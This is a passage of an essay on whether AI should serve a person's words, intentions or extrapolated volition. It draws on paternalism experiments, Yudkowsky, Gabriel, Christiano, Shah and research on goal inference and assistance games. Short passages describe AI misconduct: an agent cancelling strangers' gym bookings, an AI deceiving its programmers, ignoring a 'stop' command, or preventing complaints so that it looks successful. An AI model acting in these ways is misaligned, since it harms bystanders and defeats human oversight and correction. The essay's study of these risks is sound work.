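| Only the outcome matters, and the $4 is better | yes | yes | 35.4% |
| The $4 is better, but the worker should keep the choice | yes | no | 69.8 − 35.4 = 34.4% |
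| The gamble is better, but the worker should choose with the right odds | yes | no | 82.5 − 69.8 = 12.7% |
| Only the outcome matters, and the gamble is better | no | no | 100 − 82.5 = 17.5% |

No spectator faced more than one of the three decisions, so these inferences rest on separate groups. The last two rows are the least certain. About 30% of spectators gave the worker the gamble when they had to pick, and Bartling and colleagues infer that these spectators thought the gamble was better for the worker. Some may instead have been respecting the choice the worker was about to make, even though it rested on a mistake. Still, spectators who described themselves as willing to take risks were the least likely to pick the $4, which suggests that some relied on their own taste for gambling even though they knew the worker's.

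The reluctance to overrule also helps to explain why these adults differ from the three-year-olds. A child who brings a better cup adds something without taking anything away. Yudkowsky doesn't say whether handing Fred box B would do the same. If Fred can look inside and then either keep box B or return it and insist on A, the helper resembles the child. If he must keep box B, the helper resembles a spectator who imposes the $4.

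### Helpers who fill in the wishes themselves

Bartling and colleagues told their spectators what the worker would want, which real helpers seldom know for certain. In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2020), Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels studied what people do when they have to judge this for themselves. In Cologne, 303 participants decided which payments a later participant could choose from. One menu had three options: €15 in six months; €2 today and €9 in six months; or €4 today and €2 in six months. The participants could remove any option as long as at least one remained. They could also leave an option available but advise against it, by clicking a button or writing a message.

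Participants could give advice, so they had little need to remove options just to express an opinion. The later participant also had all the facts about the payments. Yet across the menus of this kind, participants removed the least patient option 32.7% of the time and the most patient one 5.1% of the time. Just under 45% of them removed options only in ways that forced others to be more patient, while 38.3% never removed anything. Those who restricted others' choices generally believed they were helping them, and one message they wrote was "Patience is a virtue".

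Ambuehl and colleagues found that the more patient participants were with their own money, the more patience they demanded of strangers, as if they were bringing other people's choices into line with their own ideals. If they had instead been trying to protect others from weaknesses they knew in themselves, the people who chose impatiently for themselves should have been the strictest. Strict and lenient participants alike also wrongly expected strangers to choose much as they would themselves.

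They took others' wishes into account, imposing more patience on someone they knew was unhappy about being impatient than on someone they knew was content with it. But where they lacked information about the other person's wishes, they seem to have relied on their own. In the notation for Fred, such a helper sincerely tries to maximise $U_F$ but fills gaps in their knowledge of it from $U_H$.

### Does common practice justify acting on volition?

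The experiments support part of the intuition behind volition. Three-year-olds already treat a request as a guide to the person's purpose, and most adults will correct a stranger's mistake if they can do so by telling the stranger about it. The experiments give much weaker support for acting on what someone would want instead of what they chose. Most American spectators refused to do this, even with better information about the other person's wishes than Fred's helper has. Their reluctance did not come only from doubt about what the person would want, since the researchers had removed most of that doubt.

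If a defender of CEV claims only that "helping" ordinarily means serving a person's purpose, these results are relevant evidence, and the broken cup supports the claim. But they don't settle whether anyone *ought* to help in that way, since a common and well-meant practice can still go wrong. The participants in Cologne thought they were doing good, but Ambuehl and colleagues judge the participants' restrictions misguided even by their own aims, because the restrictions rested on wrong beliefs about what others would choose.

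The same caution applies to the majority who would not overrule. Some may have respected the worker's freedom, and others may have preferred not to be responsible for the result. Whether a helper should inform or overrule depends on the stakes, the chance of error and what the person has agreed to, and we can't learn any of these from how many people chose each option. The decision also depends on whether a mistake can be corrected. For example, you can ask for the other cup if a three-year-old brings you the wrong one.

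## Should an AI serve the words, the intention or the extrapolated wish?

A powerful AI that misunderstands the purpose of a request might do something nobody can undo. It therefore matters whether the AI tries to serve a person's words, what the person meant by them, or what the person would want if they knew more.

### Why the words are not enough

Yudkowsky's story *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* shows how literal compliance goes wrong when the helper is powerful. You are in a wheelchair and your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. You have an Outcome Pump, a mindless device containing a time machine that resets time until the future you specified occurs. It doesn't take instructions in English, so you show it a photograph of your mother and set it to favour futures in which she is far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the sky,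 away from the centre of the building.

A little arithmetic explains why the Pump finds the explosion. Let $p(\omega)$ be the ordinary probability of a future $\omega$, and $r(\omega)$ the probability that the Pump resets time if that future occurs. The chance of ending up in $\omega$ is then proportional to

$$p(\omega)\,(1-r(\omega))$$

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, the Pump resets 99% of the time when a coin lands heads and 1% of the time when it lands tails, which makes the odds 99 to 1 in favour of tails. In the fire, suppose firefighters have a one-in-ten chance of getting your mother 30 metres away, and a gas explosion that would throw her 100 metres has a one-in-a-million chance. The Pump's resets depend on her distance, not on whether she survives. If it accepts 30 metres one time in a billion and 100 metres one time in a thousand, the rescue has a weight of $10^{-10}$ and the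 explosion $10^{-9}$, so the explosion is now ten times as likely as the rescue.

If you forbid explosions, the woman you wished to save from the burning building might fall from a window and break her neck instead. Yudkowsky doesn't think more exceptions would help, because you can't list in advance everything that might matter along some route out of the building. You also care about whether she is burned, whether the rescue traumatises her, and whether the family dog survives, though you would give up the dog to save her. A human rescuer doesn't need the list, because blowing up the building would never cross their mind. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". A genie that shared all your standards would be safe, but then you could just tell it to do what you should wish for.

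The Pump also has a regret button and strongly avoids futures in which you press it. In the story, a burning beam kills you before you can reach the button. A system that treats the absence of complaints as success can succeed by preventing complaints.

Yudkowsky added a note in May 2024 to correct readers who took the story to be about what an AI could understand. He explained that a superintelligence could predict how you would feel about the explosion, and that the story is about how much you would have to get it to *want*. Recent incidents with much weaker systems fit this. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes an AI agent that got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. The agent could probably have explained why people would object.

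### One request at six levels

In Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, Yudkowsky describes six degrees to which an AI might consider what its user wants and believes. His example is a request to cure cancer. To compare the six degrees, suppose Nora, a pianist, asks an AI to cure her cancer but doesn't know that the strongest drug would ruin her hearing.

1. *No understanding of intentions.* The AI might propose a plan that removes the tumour and kills Nora. It doesn't know that she would mind, so someone has to check every side effect.
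2. *Do What You Don't Know I Dislike.* The AI has a general idea that people value health. It plans to seal any blood vessels it cuts, and its users have to reject fewer plans.
3. *Do What You Know I Understood.* The AI also has a model of what Nora believes. She expects to hear normally after the treatment and the AI expects that she won't, so it points out the difference.
4. *Do What I Know I Mean.* The AI has a model of Nora's psychology that predicts her preferences. It infers that she wants to get well and go on playing the piano, and it looks for a treatment that spares her hearing.
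5. *Do What I Don't Know I Mean.* The AI extrapolates a short way and notices that some further fact might change her mind. Perhaps the tumour is growing so slowly that it will probably never make her ill.
6. *Extrapolated volition*, or CEV if it covers everyone. The AI does what Nora, or everyone, would have told it to do if they were as smart as the AI. That might be to treat her, or it might be something she would struggle to connect with her request.

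Yudkowsky says that if the AI finds a fact that might change Nora's mind, it should warn her rather than act on what it thinks she would have said, unless we greatly trust its model of her. With full extrapolation, the AI acts on its own conclusion. Similarly, the American spectators were willing to inform a mistaken worker but reluctant to overrule one. An AI could therefore be very good at predicting what Nora would want and still use the prediction only to decide what to tell her.

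Moving up the hierarchy has its own dangers. An AI with an accurate model of human psychology is better placed to deceive its programmers if something else goes wrong, and a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be a mind that could suffer. Even asking the user can be risky if the question includes an argument or an image, such as a glowing spiral, that would damage their judgment. Yudkowsky also describes a "Valley of Dangerous Complacency", in which the AI is right so often that users stop checking its plans, though it is occasionally very wrong. At ten requests a day, an AI that is right 99% of the time fails about once every ten days, but users may come to trust it as if it were right 99.999999% of the time, the other figure he mentions, which would mean about one failure in 27,000 years.

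### Gabriel's six targets

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, divides the possibilities differently. His paper *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) defines six things an AI could align with. The last column applies his definitions to Nora.

| Target | The AI does what... | In Nora's case |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | she tells it to do | It removes the tumour by any method that works |
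| Expressed intentions | she intends it to do | It removes the tumour and keeps her alive and well |
| Revealed preferences | her behaviour suggests she prefers | She has skipped check-ups for years, so it might infer that she cares little about her health |
| Informed preferences | she would want if she were rational and informed | She would accept a slightly higher risk of relapse to keep her hearing, so it uses a milder drug |
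| Interests | is objectively best for her | It might put survival first and use the strongest drug |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this | If the drug is scarce, it might give the last dose to someone who needs it more |

Gabriel finds fairly clear agreement among technical researchers that an AI shouldn't take instructions extremely literally. He thinks serving intentions is an improvement but hard to achieve, since an AI may need to understand the culture and institutions that give words their implied meaning. But people can intend foolish or cruel things, and a fast AI would face situations that nobody had formed an intention about.

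An AI that learned from behaviour could act in more of those situations. But people choose things that harm them, and some want to harm others or run their private lives. People with few opportunities may also become reconciled to having little, as Gabriel notes, quoting the economist Amartya Sen. If Nora were poor and had never thought of asking for an expensive treatment, her behaviour would suggest that she didn't want it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences aren't enough, and gives the example of someone who clicks on a link without benefiting from it.

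Informed preferences come closest to volition. Gabriel, drawing on David Hume, objects that someone can be fully informed and reason well about means while having any aim, so a well-informed sadist can remain a sadist. CEV avoids this objection only if the sadist, like the Fred who hated Steve, wishes to be a better person.

The last two targets can depart from Nora's wishes in a way the others don't. An AI serving her interests might refuse her the milder drug even if she still wanted it after learning everything about it and thinking it over for a year. An AI serving moral values might put a stranger ahead of her. CEV would protect Nora's health against her considered wishes, or favour the stranger, only if people's extrapolated wishes supported it.

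Gabriel nonetheless concludes that AI should be aligned with values. He points out that serving someone's interests isn't always permissible, since stealing might be in your interest. Moral principles can set limits and leave people free within them, as in John Stuart Mill's rule that people may act as they like unless they harm others. They can also cover fairness between people, animals and future generations. The difficulty is deciding which principles to use and who gets to choose them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* allows an AI to follow intentions within those limits, and *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) suggests that the ability to follow instructions and intentions may be a stepping stone towards alignment with values.

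### Does "do what I mean" lead back to extrapolation?

One might hope to avoid these problems by telling the AI to "do what I mean". The phrase originally described computer systems that corrected small input errors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses it in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the dangers of AI far more capable than people.

Earlier in the book, Bostrom distinguishes a genie, which carries out a command and waits for the next, from a sovereign, which acts on its own to pursue long-range objectives. According to Katja Grace's summary, *Superintelligence 15*, he says it would be nice if a genie tried to obey the intention behind a command instead of its exact words. He also says there is only a fine line between genies and sovereigns. A good enough genie, or "super-butler", shows why. If Nora tells it to keep her healthy, the command has no end point, and serving the command's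 purpose means making decisions for years, mostly about things she never mentioned.

*Superintelligence 24* (Grace, 2015) summarises Bostrom's later argument that "do what I mean" leads back towards CEV. We want to add the phrase to any goal we try to specify, and it often determines much of what we are asking for. If we could say precisely what the phrase requires, we might not need the original goal. We could just say "do what I want", which is much like CEV.

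This argument is weakest where a request has a clear meaning. Jiro, a reader replying in the discussion, says that when people speak, they definitely mean some things and leave a range of others open. "Cure illness" never means killing everyone so that nobody is ill, but it may leave open how many side effects are acceptable. Similarly, Nora's request means that she wants to survive, and the AI can know this without imagining a wiser Nora.

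The argument is stronger for whatever a request leaves open. Grace doubts that someone who gives a vague command always "really means" something specific. There may only be something they would try to mean after more thought, and this depends mostly on further facts about their brain, not on what they thought as they spoke. The AI would have to extrapolate to find it. Another reader, hairyfigment, similarly argues that testing an interpretation by whether the speaker would agree with it in some imagined situation reinvents part of CEV. The test also has to specify which situations count, or the AI might choose one in which it has tortured the speaker into agreeing.

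Even so, this is only part of CEV. William_S, who had proposed giving the AI written descriptions of what we want, accepted that his plan needed some extrapolation of volition, but pointed out that it didn't need to combine many people's volitions. The AI can also extrapolate much less than CEV does. It might only need to know what Nora would say about her hearing after a minute's explanation, which it can often find out by asking her, rather than what she would say if she were as smart as the AI.

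How far the AI has to extrapolate depends on the request. Grace gives the example "I want the world to fulfill its greatest potential", followed by a wish for all kinds of beings to thrive and "Do what I mean". This wording leaves so much open that Bostrom's conclusion seems right. But an AI that understands a request to cure one patient doesn't necessarily have to work out the full volition of the person asking.

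### The case for stopping at intention

Paul Christiano, an American researcher known for work on training AI from human feedback, gives a narrower aim in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). An AI A is aligned with its operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". People often call this intent alignment, and Christiano used that name on the podcast AXRP (2021).

The definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge. An AI that buys apples because it thinks H likes them is still aligned, even if H prefers oranges. Christiano intends the definition *de dicto*, so the AI only has to aim at whatever H wants. A helper who wants to get Fred his diamond, but gives him box A because the helper is also wrong about which box holds it, would count as aligned too.

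Christiano separates getting an AI to try to do the right thing from finding out what the right thing is. A broader definition of alignment would include many problems that he considers much less urgent and expects to need quite different methods. An aligned AI would also try to clarify its operator's wishes in the way the operator wants. To decide whether to ask if the operator prefers apples or oranges, it would weigh how much the choice matters, how sure it is of the answer, and how annoying the question would be.

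This is a good reason for not making the first builders solve all of ethics, but it doesn't quite establish where they should stop. Christiano calls "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying". If the phrase means H's volition, then an intent-aligned AI is trying to serve volition. The case for stopping at intention therefore also depends on people being able to notice and correct an honest helper's mistakes. That's easy with apples, but Christiano allows that an aligned AI could overlook a bad side effect or even build an unaligned AI by accident, and those mistakes may be much harder to reverse.

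Rohin Shah (2018), in *Do what we mean vs. do what we say*, distinguishes systems that pursue a goal someone has written down (do what we say) from systems that pursue a goal hidden from them (do what we mean). The second kind might treat a written goal as evidence about the real one. But if the real goal isn't among the possibilities it considers, it can become certain of a wrong answer, and the results can be arbitrarily bad. As a safeguard, Shah considers adding a layer that does what we say to an AI whose core does what we mean. This AI would shut down when told to, even if it were certain that we were making a mistake.

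Literal compliance is an advantage in one case, when you tell an AI to stop. An AI that interpreted "stop" in light of your deeper wishes could decide that you didn't really want it to stop. But the safeguard can't depend on the command giving the AI new information, because, as Charlie Steiner observes in a comment on the proposal, our objection adds none when the AI knows vastly more than we do. He says we are then only hoping that we have programmed it to listen.

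Another commenter, avturchin, gives a different reason to take words seriously. Suppose you like apples and oranges equally and ask your robot for an apple. If the robot consults only your preferences from before you spoke, it might bring half of each. But you may value having made a choice. Your request then helps determine which fruit you want, so the robot can't replace it with a better reading of your tastes.

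Some requests are so broad that the people making them don't know what they mean. Shah replies that you shouldn't ask an AI to pursue general, long-term preferences without a way to say that you have changed your mind. When someone asks him to protect nature, he takes them to mean that he should act now, do nothing drastic that conflicts with their other concerns, and defer to them if they change their mind later. The original intention therefore allows for a change of mind, and the AI responds to that change when the person makes it instead of predicting it. Shah later became less happy with his definition because an AI won't necessarily learn a hidden goal from the right evidence, but his point about changing your mind doesn't depend on that definition.

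### Limited tasks before CEV

Yudkowsky's later recommendation is closer to Christiano's and Shah's than the 2004 essay might suggest. On Arbital, he suggests CEV as a goal for a project's second AI, after a limited one he calls a Task AGI (artificial general intelligence). CEV would give an AI an open-ended mission, and even terms such as "know more" are complicated and depend on values. The builders might first need an AI that does what they know they mean, so that they could explain CEV to it.

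Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an AI that carries out a series of orders, each of which it can complete with limited effort and resources. If you ask it to paint one car pink, it paints one car and stops. It can ask its users questions before and during the task, and it needs only as much power as the task requires. Its builders have to describe only what counts as doing the task safely, which might be simpler than describing everything people value.

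*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* claims that no wish smaller than a whole morality is safe, but it makes an exception for genies that aren't very powerful or intelligent. A Task AGI is partly an attempt to keep the genie weak enough for that exception to apply. Its builders would also try to make it avoid all unnecessary side effects and report any large ones it expected, so that it wouldn't need a complete account of which effects are harmful. Yudkowsky thinks this might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

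An AI that follows orders also has drawbacks. People have to keep giving the orders, and they could use the AI's power for themselves. Checking its plans may also help less than it seems. The AI could describe the outcome to its users before it acts, but *Superintelligence 15* points out that the future is too complicated to describe in full, so the AI has to choose what to mention. If it is wrong about what they care about, and doesn't know how it is wrong, it may leave out what they would have objected to.

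Christiano doubted that actual orders were much safer than predicted ones. In a comment exchange with Yudkowsky, he described a variant of the genie that consults a person only occasionally. The rest of the time, it predicts what the person would have said and acts on that. He argued that this AI would fail catastrophically only if it predicted badly or if the original genie would have failed too, and that even a crude model of a person would predict that they wouldn't order their own death. It would also avoid waiting for people, which he thought would soon become impractical.

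Yudkowsky replied that predicting people well enough is probably much harder than getting an AI to make a burrito with few side effects. He also worried that an AI searching for proposals people would approve might find one that would kill them and that they would approve by mistake.

An order, whether actual or predicted, is not a volition. If Nora would ask for the strongest drug because she doesn't know how it would affect her hearing, a perfect prediction of her order includes that mistake. To serve her better than an AI that waited for her order, an AI that acted on the prediction would first need to tell her about the effect or predict what she would say once she knew.

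### Flourishing without an agreed endpoint

Waiting for CEV doesn't settle what AI should do for people in the meantime, beyond obeying them and avoiding harm. Laukkonen and colleagues want AI to support human flourishing now, which they say includes health, purpose, character and close relationships. They argue that avoiding harm leaves a large range of behaviour that is merely "not unsafe". A system could stay within that range and still flatter or distract its users.

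Laukkonen and colleagues don't require people's extrapolated wishes to agree before an AI supports their flourishing. They expect the good life to differ between people, cultures and situations, and want users and communities to decide which aims a system pursues. Some people might choose an AI that just follows instructions, and others might choose one that supports their long-term development. Nora could ask for help thinking about what she wants from the next ten years, while the patient in the next bed asks only for help booking appointments.

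This gives people a say in the system's aims as well as in each request, and nobody has to compute an ideal version of them first. But it relies on the judgment they have today. Nora might sign up for guidance because she is as wrong about what it will be like as Fred was about the boxes. Her consent at the start is therefore not enough. She would also need to be able to change the system's aims, or leave the system, once she had seen what following those aims was like.

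## How could an AI infer the wish behind a request?

Yudkowsky remarks that people don't come with a screen on which others can read their volition. A helper has only a person's words and actions, and what it knows about people and the world. Most research on goal inference therefore starts with a model of how aims and beliefs lead people to speak and act, then uses it to find the aims and beliefs that would best explain what a person said or did. *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, presents an early version, in which the observer assumes that people tend to act rationally to achieve their goals.

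### One request, two conclusions

Let $g$ be a person's aim, $b$ their belief about the facts and $u$ the words they use. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each combination of aim and belief once they have spoken:

$$P(g,b\mid u)=\frac{P(u\mid g,b)\,P(b\mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g',b'}P(u\mid g',b')\,P(b'\mid g')\,P(g')}$$

$P(g)$ is the probability of the aim before the request is made, $P(b\mid g)$ is the probability of the belief for someone with that aim, and $P(u\mid g,b)$ is the probability that someone with that aim and belief would make this request. The denominator adds up the same product for every combination of aim and belief, so that the probabilities sum to 1.

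Suppose that before Fred speaks, an AI estimates a 0.9 probability that he wants the diamond and a 0.1 probability that he wants box A itself, perhaps because it was his mother's. The AI knows the diamond is in box B, but estimates a 0.8 probability that Fred thinks it is in A, whichever of the two he wants. If he wants the diamond, he will ask for the box he thinks it is in, and if he wants box A, he will ask for A wherever the diamond is. Fred then asks for A.

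| Fred wants | He thinks the diamond is in | Probability before | Chance he asks for A | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the diamond | A | 0.72 | 1 | 0.88 |
| the diamond | B | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| box A itself | A | 0.08 | 1 | 0.10 |
| box A itself | B | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |

The probability that he would ask for A was 0.72 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.82, so the probability that he wants the diamond, given that he asked for A, is 0.72 / 0.82, or about 0.88. That is almost the same as before he asked, but his request has raised the probability that he is wrong about where the diamond is from 0.80 to 0.98.

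Now suppose that Fred watched someone put the diamond in B. If he wanted the diamond, he would ask for A only by a slip, say 5% of the time. The probability that he wants the diamond is then

$$\frac{0.9\times 0.05}{0.9\times 0.05+0.1\times 1}=\frac{0.045}{0.145}\approx 0.31$$

He probably wants the box. If the AI had to hand over one box, and Fred would value either aim equally, it should give him B in the first case and A in the second, even though he said the same thing both times. Most of the eighteen-month-olds in the caterpillar experiment made the same switch, depending on what the man knew.

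An AI can go wrong by assuming that Fred knows everything it knows. It would then attribute the 5% figure to Fred, even though he never saw where the diamond went, conclude that he wants box A for its own sake, and give it to him. A helper that took his request literally would also give him box A, without calculating any probabilities.

The starting probabilities matter too. If the AI had begun 99% sure that Fred wanted the diamond, and Fred asked for A after seeing the diamond go into B, the AI would still be 83% sure that he wanted it and would conclude that the request was probably a slip. Bayes' rule determines how far to move from a starting estimate, but the AI has to get that estimate from elsewhere, such as how other people behave or what Fred has wanted before.

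### A student looking for lunch

People seem to reason about each other in roughly this way, at least in simple cases. In an experiment from *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011), participants watched animations of a hungry student leaving his office. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, which has only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck, and turns back to eat Korean food.

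Participants concluded that he wanted Mexican food most and had wrongly expected to find a Mexican food truck behind the building, even though no such truck appears in the animation.

The researchers' computer model reaches the same conclusion by trying out many combinations of tastes and starting beliefs. For each one, it works out how a sensible student would move, given that every step has a small cost and that he learns what is in any spot he can see. It then gives more weight to the combinations that make his actual path more likely. It doesn't assume that he always makes the best move. The probability of an action $a$ rises with its expected utility, $EU$:

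$$P(a\mid b,g)\propto e^{\beta\,EU(a\mid b,g)}$$

If $\beta$ is 0, the student acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows he chooses the best action more reliably. This formula could produce the 5% slip in Fred's case. Suppose the diamond is worth 100, an empty box is worth 0, and Fred is sure the diamond is in B. A $\beta$ of about 0.03 then gives him roughly a 5% chance of asking for A.

Sixteen people rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed at the start. The table shows how closely their ratings correlated with the full model and with two simpler ones. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

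| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| The student learns as he walks | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| He knows where every truck is from the start | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| He has beliefs but never updates them | 0.61 | 0.39 |

The model that assumes the student has full knowledge does badly on desires as well as beliefs. So a helper that only needs to know what someone wants still has to consider what they believe.

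Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, got nearly the same figures over 73 scenarios, 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. The design and number of participants match the 2011 study, so this looks like a new analysis of the same experiment, not a replication. The paper adds a useful comparison with a formula that ignores mental states and uses only the direction the student walks. This formula matched people's belief ratings about as well as the full model did (0.77), but it did worse on desires (0.62), and its predictions bunched together, unlike people's ratings.

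In one experiment, 176 people had to infer the locations of three food carts from a man's tastes in food and the route he took. A model's answers correlated with theirs at 0.91. A helper can learn from a request in the same way. If Fred wants a diamond and has looked inside the boxes, but the AI hasn't, his asking for box A is good evidence that the diamond is there. If the AI had thought it was elsewhere, it shouldn't start by assuming that Fred is wrong.

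These correlations show that the model's inferences about a cartoon student are much like people's, but they can't show that it finds out what someone really wants, because the student doesn't want anything. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that people may expect others to act rationally in situations where those others don't.

### Mistakes and temptations

Some people know all the facts and still fail to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a model that allows for temptation as well as false beliefs. In the simplest version, a reward $d$ days away counts for only $1/(1+d)$ of its full value. Such a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, which feels like $55. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because these feel like $3.44 and $3.23. On day 30, they change their mind and take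 the $100.

Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth has similar tastes but expects to be tempted, so she takes a longer route to the café. Under a model that treats every departure from the best plan as a random slip, both of them count as careless. With a model that includes temptation, an AI can infer that Alice values the café more than the doughnuts, though not by much, since she gave in.

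Suppose a noodle shop on Beth's longer route is closed. She may have wanted noodles, found the door locked and settled for the café. Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain a walk like this in their own words, and their three most common explanations were also the three that the model rated highest. A mistaken belief that the noodle shop was open ranked above a plan to avoid temptation. If Beth did want noodles, we learn little about how much she likes the café from her ending up there.

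In Evans and colleagues' last experiment, 50 people saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model put the probability that the person preferred the café at 0.59, and 54% of participants thought the person did. This is weak evidence for the agreement that Evans and colleagues report. The margin of error was 7 points either way, so participants may have been evenly split, and 0.59 is one model's confidence, while 54% is a share of people. The stronger evidence is that about half the participants didn't conclude that the person preferred doughnuts, whereas a model without temptation did, because the person chose them more often.

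The model also makes a value judgment by assuming that Alice's real preferences are the utilities she would assign without any discount for delay, and that the pull of the doughnut shop interferes with them. That may be right for someone who wants to eat better. But another Alice who took exactly the same walk could know all about her weakness for doughnuts and be glad of it. The participants in Cologne who limited strangers to patient options made a similar judgment on other people's behalf.

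### When the person knows there is a helper

The student and Alice do not know that anyone is studying their movements, while Fred knows he is talking to a helper. This changes what the helper can infer from his behaviour.

Inverse reinforcement learning methods estimate what someone values from their behaviour, assuming that the behaviour serves those values well. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that this assumption rules out good teaching. Someone who silently makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches a robot very little. Explaining the steps and showing the robot where the spare coffee is would teach it more. They therefore described the problem as a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what earns it. Researchers now call these assistance games, and Laidlaw,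 Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trace the idea to the 2016 paper and to work by Fern and colleagues from 2014.

In one of the 2016 examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so if she thought only about her own turn, she would make two staples. The robot would then conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.90. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.10 on the robot's, because it infers from her choice that she likes the two almost equally.

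A robot that thought a person was choosing only for herself could conclude that she valued the options exactly equally. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that what an act reveals depends on everything the person would have done if they had wanted something else, and illustrates it with a person and a robot taking turns to build a shape out of blocks.

To infer the wish behind a request, the AI needs to know how Fred talks as well as what he believes. Suppose that if Fred wanted the diamond, he would say "the diamond, please" three times out of four and name a box only the fourth time. In the case where he probably thinks the diamond is in box A, the chance that he would ask for box A if he wanted the diamond falls from 0.8 to 0.2. If he does ask for box A, the probability that he wants the diamond is then only 0.18 / 0.28, or about 0.64.

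The original game doesn't quite fit Fred because both players can see the state of the world. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the human "a full information agent". They used this property to make the games much easier to solve. They also dropped the requirement that the person act rationally, so their robot could allow for a Fred who often picks the wrong box. But the game cannot represent a false belief about where the diamond is, and Fred's false belief is the whole reason for distinguishing his request from his volition.

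### Words and actions together

People usually leave a lot out when they ask for help, and expect the listener to fill it in from what they are doing. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built a helper called CLIPS that combines the two sources of evidence. It assumes that the person has a plan $\pi$ for both of them, carries out their own part, and describes some of the plan aloud. A language model estimates how likely someone with that plan would be to use those words. In simplified form, the probability of an aim given actions $a$ and words $u$ is

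$$P(g\mid a,u)\propto P(g)\sum_{\pi}P(\pi\mid g)\,P(a\mid \pi)\,P(u\mid \pi)$$

The method was tested on 30 puzzles in which a person wants one of four gems, often behind locked doors that need keys of the right colour. In one puzzle, the person asks for a red key when there are three, and the helper works out which one from where the person is heading. In another, the person asks for one red key but needs two to reach the gem, and the helper brings both. In a household version, someone puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the helper has to infer that the person wants three of each.

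On the gem puzzles, CLIPS gave the true aim an average probability of 0.74 when it used both words and actions. The average was 0.55 with only the words and 0.31 with only the actions. CLIPS started by treating the four gems as equally likely, so 0.31 is barely better than the 0.25 expected from guessing. The average for 100 human participants was 0.67. GPT-4V, a leading model at the time, scored 0.29, but that is weak evidence about current models.

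The helper also had to avoid drawing conclusions from its own behaviour. If it had stood still so far and treated this as part of the person's plan, it might infer that they had a goal they needed no help with, and keep standing still. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore had it learn only from what the person does and says.

CLIPS can fill in what a person leaves out, but it isn't designed to detect what they have got wrong. Like the original assistance games, it assumes the person plans from the true state of the world. It also evaluates every possible aim one by one, which is practical for four gems but not for most of what people ask for.

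### From four gems to 10<sup>400</sup> houses

Until recently, assistance games had around ten possible aims or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues used a version of Minecraft in which a person builds a house and an assistant helps without seeing the design. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible designs, too many for the assistant to list. Instead, it plans using a neural network's predictions of which kind of block belongs in each place and what the person will do next.

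The researchers needed a realistic simulated builder to train the assistant with. Simulated builders trained only to do as well as possible were far too good, finishing about 96% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people. They were also poor at predicting what real people would do. The best results came from combining planning with imitation of recorded human play.

With this builder, the assistant placed about 26% of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper cut them only to 241. Real players rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it would remove the other extra blocks.

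This greatly increases the number of aims an AI can consider, but the players were in an easier position than Fred. They could see the finished house as a transparent blueprint laid over the game, so they knew everything they needed to know about what they were building.

### Language models as models of people

*CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) notes that the older Bayesian methods require researchers to specify the possible goals by hand, which makes them hard to use with open-ended requests. Much of the work since then uses language models to fill in what researchers did not specify. Because these models learn from vast amounts of human writing, they can suggest that a man who asks for a box may want what is in it.

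In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot and a person see a construction from different sides. For each design the person might have in mind, a language model predicts what the person would do next, using the person's view and not the robot's. It then compares these predictions with what the person did, which gives the robot a probability for each design. This follows the same steps as the calculation for Fred, with a language model estimating the chance that he would ask for A.

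Other systems leave even less to the researcher. *Who Knows What* (2026) describes AutoToM, which selects the mental states that matter in each case and works out how they depend on each other. In one of the tests in *MindZero* (2026), the helper must generate plausible goals by itself and update them at every step while someone assembles coloured blocks. If the helper waits until it is sure, the person will already have done most of the work, but if it acts on an early wrong guess, it will have to change course later.

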